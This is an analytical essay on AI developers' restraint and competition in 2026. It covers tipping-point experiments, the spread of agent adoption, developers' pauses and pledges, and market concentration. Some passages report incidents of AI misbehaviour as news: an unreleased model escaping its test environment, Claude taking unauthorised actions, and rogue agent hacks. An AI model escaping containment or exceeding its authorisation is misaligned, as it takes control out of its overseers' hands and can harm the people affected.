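Restraint is vulnerable because one actor's defection can remove part of its value for the others. In the earlier payoff model, an actor with V = 10, d = 6 and r = 4 loses 4 by deploying while everyone else holds back, but gains 4 by deploying after somebody else has. Competition also leads firms to follow a defector when customers all move to the most capable product, because a firm that doesn't follow loses nearly everything.

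Agents become more useful as more firms adopt them if those firms share add-ons, standards or trained staff. A business might have little use for an agent that negotiates with suppliers until the suppliers have agents too. A firm that is unsure about agents may also take a competitor's purchase as a sign that the competitor tested them and liked the results. Adoption that spreads this way can easily reverse, because later adopters are mostly copying earlier ones and their purchases add little new information. One well-publicised failure might then change many minds.

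Firms may also adopt a technology at the same time without influencing each other, because it has become cheaper or better for all of them. Which firms follow depends on which of the four explanations is correct.

| Explanation | Who should adopt next | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost customers | Direct competitors of the adopter | Firms in other markets don't react |
| Greater usefulness | Firms that share its partners, standards or software | The total number of users matters, even if none are rivals |
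| Evidence that it works | Firms that know least about the technology | A visible failure slows adoption, and firms that ran their own tests react less |
| Lower cost or a better model | Any firm for which it now pays | Adoption rises after a price cut or release, even where no rival has adopted |

### Do firms copy their rivals?

Executives may not know how much their rivals influenced them, or may prefer to give a better-sounding reason. Experiments that change what firms believe about their rivals avoid this problem. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Competing in the Dark* describes one that researchers ran with roughly 3,000 Italian firms as part of a long-running Bank of Italy survey. They asked firms how many competitors had already adopted advanced technologies, then gave a randomly chosen group of the firms the true figures. Because the choice was random, falling prices and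 better models can't explain a later difference between the firms that got the figures and those that didn't.

*The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025) found that most firms had greatly underestimated adoption among their competitors. A firm's planned use of robotics rose by 0.735 percentage points for each extra point in the share of competitors it expected to adopt the technology. The study found no significant effect on AI adoption but couldn't rule out a modest one.

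*Innovation without Borders* (Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment that did find an effect for AI. When a firm expected one more percent of its domestic peers to invest in AI, its own expected investment rate rose by 0.570 percentage points. The expected share of foreign peers had no significant effect. If firms mainly treated adoption as evidence that AI works, foreign firms should have influenced them too, so the result points towards domestic competition. But firms may also think that foreign companies are too different to learn from.

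Both effects are below 1, so a push would spread for a while and then die out. A runaway cascade would require each adoption to trigger more than one other. With an effect of 0.57, an outside push that led 10 percent of firms to invest would bring in another 5.7 percent, which would bring in 3.2 percent, and so on until about 23 percent had invested. But these figures are averages, and as in Granovetter's crowds, there may still be a point at which a few more adoptions would set off many others. They also measure firms' plans to invest in AI, not developers' decisions to loosen restraints on their agents.

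People who aren't competitors can also influence each other strongly. LeadDev's *AI-coding agents spread through peer pressure, not mandates* (2026) reports on tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers who got access to command-line coding agents early in 2026. If more than a quarter of an engineer's wider group of peers used the tool, the engineer's odds of trying it were about three times as high. Some of this could be because engineers in the same part of a company share managers and kinds of work. Whether engineers kept using the tool depended on how well it fitted their work, so widespread trials may not lead to lasting use.

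### The 25 percent figure

People often cite 25 percent as the share of a group that can tip the rest. The figure comes from an experiment that Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) describe in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, randomly paired players saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name.

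Centola and colleagues then added confederates, who always typed the same new name. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 percent, an average of 6 percent of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where they made up 25 to 31 percent, between 72 and 100 percent of the other players adopted it. One pair of groups differed by a single confederate, and the new name spread only in the group with the extra one.

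The largest minority that failed was 21 percent and the smallest that succeeded was 25 percent, so the experiment located the tipping point for this game fairly precisely. But it had only ten groups, and Centola and colleagues warn against treating 25 percent as a universal value. In their model, it takes a larger minority to tip people with longer memories. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) reports estimates of between 3.5 and 40 percent from other studies.

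The share of a group needed to overturn a convention varies even more among AI agents than among people. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar game with groups of language models. The share needed to overturn a name ranged from 2 percent with one model to 67 percent with another, and it also depended on which name the group had started with.

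A larger problem with applying the naming game to AI developers is that its players had no reason to prefer the new name, while a developer may profit from deploying. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) included such a benefit. Its 1,020 students played in 54 groups, nearly all of 20 people. At first, every student earned more from choosing blue than green, but over time each came to earn more from green. In every round, a student paid a penalty if a randomly chosen partner had picked the other colour, and the penalty was larger when more of the group chose the other colour.

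Let b be the benefit of choosing the preferred colour and p the largest possible penalty. The group should tip once the share choosing green passes

0.5 − 0.5 × b/p.

| b/p | Share needed to tip the group | Groups that switched to green |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| 0.40 | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| 0.54 | 23% | 5 of 6 |

The model predicted that groups would rarely change if the share needed was above about 35 percent, and its predictions were correct for 23 of the 24 test groups. An AI developer's threshold should likewise fall as its private gain from deploying rises. If b is at least p, the threshold is zero, so the developer doesn't need anyone else to go first.

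### How fast agents are spreading

The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people about their organisations in May and June 2026 (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). Among those at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40 percent said their organisation was scaling AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Among those at smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22 percent.

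An organisation can count as "scaling" agents even if it does so in only one department. Across all respondents, only 12 percent were scaling agents in IT, where scaling was most common, and 3 percent in manufacturing. The survey defined agents as systems that can plan and carry out several steps by themselves, but these figures don't show how often a person has to approve a step. An organisation can scale closely supervised agents without defecting in the sense used here.

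The US Census Bureau asks businesses about AI in general rather than agents. *AI adoption slows for large firms as small businesses advance*, a summary by the software vendor Eastgate Software, puts use among firms with at least 250 employees at just over 13 percent in mid-2025, before it slipped towards 12 percent. Use among firms with one to four employees passed 10 percent that August. Small firms were catching up in general AI use while large firms were pulling ahead with agents, so it matters which technology and period an adoption curve describes.

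McKinsey's figures look more like gradual diffusion than a cascade. Adoption by large organisations rose quickly, from 27 to 40 percent in a year, but smaller organisations didn't follow. An ordinary S-shaped diffusion curve through those two points would reach about 55 percent in 2027, so a figure far above that would be a better sign of a cascade. Two surveys aren't enough to tell which is happening, and Granovetter's model can also produce a steady rise, because people join one at a time when thresholds run evenly from 0 to 99.

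Adoption patterns also have good explanations that don't involve rivals. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), which uses data from ChatGPT's business customers, links early adoption to an organisation's size and its intangible assets, such as software and know-how. This may be why smaller organisations haven't followed. One in five of McKinsey's respondents also said that operating costs had limited their use of AI. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (2026) studies how firms use generative AI to manipulate reviews, and finds the strongest changes around the release of new models rather than falls in cost. A strong new model could lead many firms to adopt agents in the same month, which would look like a cascade even if they paid no attention to each other.

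### The gene-edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. Scientists widely agreed that it was too early to do this. A third child from his project was born in 2019.

CRISPR was cheap, and laboratories in many countries could have copied He Jiankui, but no other scientist announced the birth of a gene-edited baby in the years that followed. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, came closest when he said in 2019 that he wanted to implant edited embryos but would wait for official approval. Russia's health ministry called the idea premature. In Granovetter's terms, He Jiankui had a threshold of 0, but nobody with a threshold of 1 was free to act.

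Fertility clinics had none of the three reasons to follow He Jiankui. They lost no patients to him, because couples could already avoid passing on HIV by washing the father's sperm, which was safer and cheaper. One edited baby didn't make editing another more useful. The evidence was also discouraging, because he had failed to reproduce the natural mutation he was trying to copy, and nobody could know for years whether the children would stay healthy.

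He was also punished heavily for acting alone. His university dismissed him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019. It is hard to tell how much the punishment deterred others, because they had little to gain anyway. If many parents had wanted edited babies, a prison sentence in China might not have stopped a clinic in a country with weaker laws.

By contrast, a company that removes an approval step from its agents can attract customers within weeks, its rivals can see their own customers leave, and it usually breaks no law. The gene-editing case is therefore encouraging mainly for kinds of autonomy that few customers want yet.

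### How small is too small?

A defection spreads only if the defector takes enough business from at least one rival to make following worthwhile. Suppose a developer earns 100 a year from its agents, and expects looser approvals to cost it 4 a year in accidents and win back half of any business it has lost. It should follow once it has lost more than 8 percent of its revenue. If it has lost only 5 percent, following would win back 2.5 a year and cost 4, so it would do better to accept the loss.

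Even if one developer follows a defector, the others may not. In the next table, which uses made-up numbers, an outsider with 5 percent of the market defects. Each of five developers follows if the market share of actors that have already loosened their agents reaches that developer's threshold.

| Developer | Its market share | Its threshold | Share already loosened when it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
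| A | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| B | 15% | 12% | 15% |
| C | 20% | 25% | 30% |
| D | 20% | 45% | 50% |
| E | 30% | 65% | 70% |

In this example, all five rivals follow the outsider. If the outsider had only 4 percent of the market, none would, because A has the lowest threshold and wouldn't follow until the outsider had 5 percent. If B's threshold were 16 percent instead of 12, the cascade would stop at A. A defector can therefore start a cascade only if its market share reaches the lowest threshold, and how far the cascade spreads depends on the gaps between the rivals' thresholds.

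Andreoni and colleagues found something similar when they offered a reward to the four people in each group who had chosen the eventual winning colour for the longest. A set of early movers formed in all six groups, but only three groups tipped. The reward encouraged people who were already almost willing to go first, but not the slightly more cautious people who had to follow them.

Who the defector is can matter as much as its size. Granovetter gives the example of a person who will join a riot once half the crowd has joined, in a crowd of 100 where 48 have rioted. The person knows 20 people in the crowd, 15 of whom have rioted. If friends count double, the weighted share of rioters is 52.5 percent, so the person joins. A frontier developer may likewise pay far more attention to one close rival than to dozens of start-ups.

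A defector's size matters much less when other companies follow because they have learned something from it. OpenClaw took no significant revenue from anyone, but it showed larger companies that many people wanted an agent with access to their whole digital lives. Even a small defector can start a cascade unless its rivals can safely ignore both the customers it wins and what its success reveals.

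### Can restraint spread in the same way?

A cascade can also run backwards. Granovetter describes how a few people leaving a riot could lead others to leave, which he calls a "reverse bandwagon". Berger, Efferson and Vogt (2021) cite simulations in which a minority can either establish or erode a norm of protecting the environment. Developers can restore limits they have removed, unless they have published the model's weights, so they could in principle follow a rival that returns to caution.

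Competition works against the spread of restraint. Each developer that holds back leaves more customers for those that don't, so the last one to hold back gives up the most customers. Restraint would have to spread for other reasons. A serious accident would be evidence that loosely supervised agents are dangerous, and even developers that had no part in it might change their minds. Restraint could also become more useful as it spread, for example if large customers or insurers began to require approval steps and developers without those steps lost business.

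Developers may also want to hold back but wrongly think that the others don't. In Andreoni and colleagues' experiment, no group changed when tipping it took 43 percent of its members. Five of six otherwise identical groups changed when students could first state their preferred colour in a poll. Faster information about what others were doing helped only one group in six, perhaps because early movers quickly saw that they were alone. The public endorsements of Amodei's call for pacing on 12 September 2026 worked somewhat like the poll, since they let rivals learn each other's preferences before anyone had to act.

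The same experiment suggests that restraint is easier to keep than to restore. When the students set the penalty for mismatches themselves, they set it so high that five of six groups stayed with blue even after nearly everyone would have been better off with green. If restraint were already normal among AI developers, similar pressure could keep a developer from loosening the limits on its agents, even when it would gain a little from loosening them. Once most developers had loosened their limits, the same pressure would discourage a developer that wanted to restore its own.

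## Have AI developers managed to hold back together?

In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading developer did so, and Amodei still thinks the idea "made little sense back then", because researchers could not have learned much about the risks of agents from the weak models of the time.

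AI developers paused several times in 2026 and signed several statements, but no pause clearly came from an agreement. Developers hold back together only if at least two of them give something up at the same time, each partly because the other does. A developer doesn't meet that standard by stopping after its own accident, or by signing a statement and carrying on as before.

### Promises with conditions

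In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy on which safeguards its models need. Earlier versions had committed it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new version Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is the clearest case in the record of competition weakening restraint, because Anthropic made its promise depend on its rivals' progress. But the promise was about the future, and Anthropic was holding back a model at the time.

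That model was Mythos, which Anthropic kept from general release until June. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting. The Next Web reports that on 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with guardrails that block high-risk requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.

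A few days earlier, Anthropic had published a paper calling for frontier developers to slow down together, but it didn't promise to slow down alone. *Same Song, New Ticker* dismisses this as "a pledge that never has to be kept", since it applied only if every rival slowed down too. That is a little harsh, because pledges helped the students in Carlsson and colleagues' experiment who were willing to contribute if the others did, although a conditional offer doesn't restrain anyone until someone accepts it.

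The employees' statement in July was also about future restraint. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* explains that the signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research if that became necessary. They did not ask for a pause. They also disagreed among themselves. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to design the mechanisms themselves before the government stepped in. More than a thousand people signed the statement, but not all of them necessarily favored slowing down, and it did not commit any company to anything.

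### Pauses after accidents

The first pauses in training came in August. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI said it had stopped, for two weeks, part of its reinforcement learning, a training stage in which a model learns from rewards. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Six days after restarting that run, it began to roll out Astra.

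Anthropic disclosed a similar pause at the end of August. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) calls it the second leading laboratory to do so, which suggests that Google, Meta and xAI had announced nothing comparable by then. Anthropic had stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its usual work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

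The two pauses probably overlapped, but each company was reacting to incidents with its own models. After an accident, r, what a company loses by holding back while others deploy, may be small or negative, because a company that carries on risks a second accident, lawsuits and losing nervous customers. The August pauses show that developers will stop when it is in their own interest. They are weaker evidence that developers would stop to protect a common limit.

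A shortage of computing power can also make a pause easier to accept. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September that at a staff meeting Altman had raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. OpenAI had also stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because Astra was using so much computing power. Altman may still have been sincere, but a company that is short of chips gives up less by training less, since it can use the chips to serve customers.

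OpenAI went further in late September. It paused other training and evaluation of its most capable models and stopped running them with tools, so it temporarily gave up its own best agents. This was the closest any developer came in 2026 to restraining autonomous agents specifically. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) relays a TechCrunch account linking the pause to a series of security incidents.

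OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards but set no date, and it is unclear how long the pause lasted. Webtekno's *Google, Claude Opus 5.5 ve GPT-6.2 Sol’a Rakip Olan Yeni Yapay Zekâ* reports that Google compared one of its own models with a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 18 November, less than eight weeks after the pause began. OpenAI may have finished training Sol before the pause.

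### Agreement in September

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what misaligned agents might do. He hoped to gain an extra year or two for safety research before models reached critical levels of capability.

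Of the essay's three steps, Anthropic committed only to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. The other two, joint limits among companies in democratic countries and an agreement with authoritarian governments, depended on others. Amodei also said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

Musk and other industry leaders also said that AI development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would have them too. He added that his company did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption to act on safety. OpenAI also postponed its plans to go public that year while it continued its safety work, which was probably a bigger sacrifice than endorsing the evaluators.

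OpenAI quickly copied Anthropic's offer of inspection, so restraint spread from one company to another. Inspection doesn't slow anyone down by itself, but it could make a later agreement possible by giving rivals some way to check each other's claims. Amodei says the evaluators have started work at Anthropic. The blogger thezvi argues that neither company has given them the full access it promised, partly because both want to protect their intellectual property.

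Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. By the end of October, Musk's xAI had released Grok 4.7. Neither release broke a promise, since nobody had agreed to a limit. Outsiders cannot tell whether the two models came out later than they would have otherwise.

Governments did little to turn the endorsements into limits. President Trump rejected calls for guardrails within days, saying AI needed only a strong and smart president, and later vowed never to "stifle" it. According to ABC News, the White House did not want the United States to lose its lead over China. Late in September the two countries agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline might stop an accident from becoming a military crisis, but it doesn't require either country to slow down.

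On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of all five American frontier developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Models of treaties predict that agreements which include everyone will place few obligations on their members. This accord is an example, since none of its reported terms requires a developer to delay a model.

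### Google's autumn

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon within two days of joining the accord and made it widely available about two weeks later. On 28 October, Google announced a successor, Carbon (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*). Google's teams had seen Carbon work on engineering problems for days at a time, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, the company's chief AI architect, said it illustrated "the pace at which we’re pushing the frontier forward", according to Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*.

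Google at first limited Carbon to a selected group of cybersecurity experts and planned to add trusted partners gradually. Business Today's *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model for cybersecurity and coding* explains that the skills that help defenders find software weaknesses can also help attackers, so Google wanted to evaluate its safeguards and hear from the first users. Mediafax's *Google lansează Gemini 4 Carbon* adds that Google takes part in voluntary testing with the US authorities before releasing models.

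Google ended the limited stage on 10 November, 13 days after first announcing Carbon, by opening the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Eight days later, it made Gemini 4 Neon available at once to paying subscribers and developers, but reserved a cybersecurity version for trusted defenders (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*). Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* counts four Gemini 4 models in roughly seven weeks.

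Google's restrictions targeted people who might misuse the models for hacking, and ordinary customers could still leave an agent to work alone for days. Google kept competing while OpenAI had paused some of its training, but this was not defection in the sense used here, because the other developers had no common limit on autonomy for Google to exceed.

### Two essays on one day

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage announcing the delay. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human intentions. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, which would make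 it different from the pauses in August and September.

He considers six weeks a lot because he estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If "a few months" means three, the delay uses up almost half of a typical lead. But such small leads also limit what Anthropic can achieve alone. If a rival is a month behind and carries on, Anthropic can delay the arrival of a model of that level by only about a month, however long it waits.

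Anthropic also adopted a waiting period. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. If a developer trained such a model every six months, the wait would lengthen each cycle by at most 8 percent, and by less if researchers made good progress with the previous model during the wait. Amodei called the waiting period an experiment and may extend it. The law he proposes would require 60 to 90 days.

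Anthropic may have given up more through other measures. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the pause will last until Anthropic improves its classifiers, the programs that detect misuse. More than 100 technical staff, including several senior leaders of capability research, were moving to safety and security work, after dozens had moved in earlier months.

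These measures came while Anthropic was speeding up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent August to October examining the company's internal data. WPXI reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and *Same Song, New Ticker* gives an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. At double speed, a year with six weeks taken out would still produce as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace. METR finished its work before the essay appeared, so its findings can't show how much the new measures will slow Anthropic down.

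A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. They proposed that developers agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and that each developer demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models cross a new threshold. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. They also said that the September pause had a "real competitive cost", and that OpenAI was making such decisions without knowing whether its rivals kept to similar standards.

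The proposal might help a little with that complaint, which is about the confidence developers need in order to hold back. OpenAI will publish its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to give developers a common yardstick. But its chief scientist concedes that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the essay doesn't specify the first threshold, who would verify compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

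Amodei still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. The blogger thezvi wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. His answer would show whether the least willing actor is preventing a pause, or whether Anthropic would keep developing AI even if all its rivals agreed to stop.

### Did a rival's progress cut any pause short?

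The table lists the main cases in 2026 in which a developer held something back.

| Period | What the developer held back | How long | What rivals did meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic: general release of Mythos | About 4 months | OpenAI had GPT-5.5 by May |
| August | OpenAI: part of its training | 2 weeks, longer for its largest run | Anthropic paused some training too |
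| Summer | Anthropic: training of some unreleased models | Several weeks | OpenAI paused some training too |
| From late September | OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use of its best models | Unclear | Google released Argon and Carbon |
| 28 October to 10 November | Google: general access to Carbon | 13 days | Anthropic released Fable 5.2 |
| From November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least 6 weeks planned | Google released Neon |

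No developer has said that it ended a pause because of a rival. The most likely case is Anthropic's pause on Mythos. By May, OpenAI had GPT-5.5, which AISI grouped with Mythos for its jump in hacking ability, so Anthropic was gaining less by holding Mythos back. But Anthropic may have had other reasons to end the pause. Its guardrails may have been ready by June, and it had just taken its first formal step towards selling shares.

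In August, a lack of information may have mattered more than competition. OpenAI restarted its largest run three days before Anthropic disclosed its own pause, so OpenAI may not have known that a close rival had also stopped.

There is better evidence that developers expect competition to limit their restraint. Anthropic made its February promise conditional on having a lead, and warned in its share prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". These expectations may be correct, but they don't show that any particular pause would have lasted longer without competition.

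Dates alone are unlikely to show whether rivals' launches lead developers to end their pauses. Between 22 September and 18 November, Anthropic and Google released or announced a major model about every ten days. If launches came at random at that rate, a pause would have a 50 percent chance of ending in the week after a launch, even if the launches had no influence on it. Five pauses in a row would have to end that way before the chance of coincidence fell to about 3 percent.

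A better test would compare each pause with the conditions for ending it that the developer wrote down beforehand. If the developer resumed training without meeting them, soon after its managers learned of a rival's progress, competition would be the natural explanation. If it extended the pause despite such news, that would count against the idea that developers move as fast as their least restrained rival. Anthropic's delay could provide a test in January, because Amodei has promised to extend it if progress on safety is unsatisfactory. But outsiders would learn little unless Anthropic or its evaluators published the conditions and whether Anthropic had met them.

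### Caution, marketing or self-protection

*Same Song, New Ticker* interprets the November delay as marketing. Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed that it was delaying pretraining "for more than a month", and described this as a risk to investors. Anthropic went public on 19 November, raising $81 billion, and eleven days later publicly presented the same delay as leadership on safety. It still released its products on schedule, with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 coming out ten days before the listing.

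The timing is suggestive but doesn't prove much. Anthropic launched products so often in 2026, and spent so much of the year preparing to sell shares, that almost any warning would have come close to one or the other. The November essay also appeared after the sale, too late to raise the price Anthropic received. Even if Anthropic advertised the delay, it could still have been a real sacrifice. *Same Song, New Ticker* acknowledges that the prospectus is some of the best evidence that the delay was real, because a false statement there carries legal risk.

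Another possibility is that leading companies want everyone to slow down so that they can keep their position. Smaller firms also raise this objection. Such a motive explains a call for industry-wide rules better than it explains a delay by one company, because that delay gives rivals time to catch up. At the end of October, the best models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI scored 59, 58 and 57 on the same benchmark index, so none of the three had much of a public lead to protect. Anthropic might have had a larger lead in unreleased models.

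The main evidence that the companies' caution was real is that they made sacrifices, moving senior researchers away from capability work and holding back a finished model for four months. But even these measures partly served the companies themselves. Anthropic delayed its next model mainly to protect the weights and improve alignment. The weights are among its most valuable property, so even a company that cared nothing for anyone else's safety would have a reason to prevent their theft.

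## Does concentrating capability make restraint easier?

At the end of October 2026, the best models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were so close in capability that none of the three companies could pause for long without falling behind. Restraint might be easier if one company were far ahead, or if there were only one. But people who call an industry "concentrated" may mean that few actors are capable, that one of them is well ahead of the others, or that newcomers can hardly get in, and each of these affects restraint differently.

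### Number, closeness and entry

The table compares four made-up industries. A developer can hold back a new agent without losing its position until somebody else can offer one as good. Developers that aren't holding back improve at their usual pace. All times are in months.

| Industry | Leader's lead | Time a newcomer needs to match the leader | How long the leader can wait alone | How long everyone can wait together |
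|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equals, hard to enter | 0 | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| One leader and five distant followers, hard to enter | 12 | 36 | 12 | 36 |
| One leader and five distant followers, easy to enter | 12 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| One developer, easy to enter | No rival | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If it is hard for new developers to enter, an industry with two equal developers is under more pressure than one with a leader and five distant followers. The leader can wait a year without anyone else's agreement, but either of the two equals would lose its position as soon as it waited alone. They could wait three years only if they both agreed to. If entry is easy, every developer can wait less time, even one with no current rivals.

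Market shares can hide this difference. Competition authorities often measure concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage shares. The total is 5,000 for two equal firms and 5,750 for a leader with 75 percent of the market and five followers with 5 percent each, so the two industries look about equally concentrated.

Boeing and Airbus, which build nearly all large airliners, resemble the two equals. Boeing had only one serious rival, yet Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the limitations of its 737 Max, which led to deaths.

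### Who has the chips

The supply of AI chips depends on very few companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost every leading AI chip, and that Nvidia accounts for over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, according to WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, a briefing by a data vendor.

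A few companies also own most AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. But OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the computing power they use, so ownership doesn't show how much each developer can use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates use separately, in the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

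| Developer | Computing power used, end of 2025 | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

No developer is far ahead in computing power. OpenAI's roughly quadrupled in 2025, and at that rate even xAI, in fifth place, was only about nine months behind. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five largest developers together used less than half of the world's total. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power has been growing faster than the industry's. If their combined share started at a fifth and grew by a third each year, it would reach about four-fifths within five years.

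The difference between countries is much larger. Since 2022, 72 percent of AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Yet in March 2026 the best Chinese model was less than three percentage points behind the best American one (The Next Web, 2026), even though private investment in AI was 23 times higher in the United States. Concentrated computing power hasn't given American developers an equally large lead in model performance.

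### What it costs to enter

Joining the frontier of AI development has become very expensive. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* includes a chart showing that the most expensive training run costs roughly ten times as much as the most expensive one did when GPT-4 came out in 2023.

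Staying a few months behind the leading AI companies is much cheaper than leading. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D computing in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final training of released models. Most of the rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. A company that learns which experiments worked can skip many of them. Over twelve months that partly overlapped with 2024, two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, spent $216 million (about 4 percent of OpenAI's figure) and $141 million (about 3 percent) on R&D computing.

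It isn't certain that copying explains the low cost, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. If followers were skipping experiments, final training should take up a larger share of their spending than of OpenAI's. The share was 23 percent at MiniMax, but 12 percent at Z.ai, which is close to OpenAI's 10 percent.

Expensive chips do even less to prevent people from running existing agents. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could support between 33 and 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models. Controlling the supply of new chips could therefore slow the training of new models without doing much to restrain agents built on existing ones.

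### Fewer parties, and a lead to spend

The simplest argument for concentration is that fewer actors have to agree. If all developers have to watch each other, there is one pair to monitor with two developers, 10 with five and 45 with ten. Fewer actors also mean fewer chances for one developer to cause harm by acting on an over-optimistic estimate. In the earlier example of the unilateralist's curse, the probability of a harmful release was 0.58 with five developers and 0.16 with one.

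Another argument is that a leader has time to be careful. A developer that is twelve months ahead could spend six of them on testing and still be first. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 followed the same logic and committed the company to pause for inadequate safeguards only if it had a significant lead. Race models in which competitors can see each other's progress also predict that the winner will be safer when its lead is larger.

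Economic research on innovation gives this argument some support. In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) start from the idea that a firm innovates for the increase in profit it expects. Suppose two equally advanced firms each earn 40, and one that got a step ahead would earn 60, a gain of 20. If tougher competition lowers the profit of level firms to 10, the gain from getting ahead rises to 50, so both firms try harder to get ahead. But a firm that is behind and earns nothing would gain 40 by catching up under mild competition and only 10 under tough competition, so it may stop trying.

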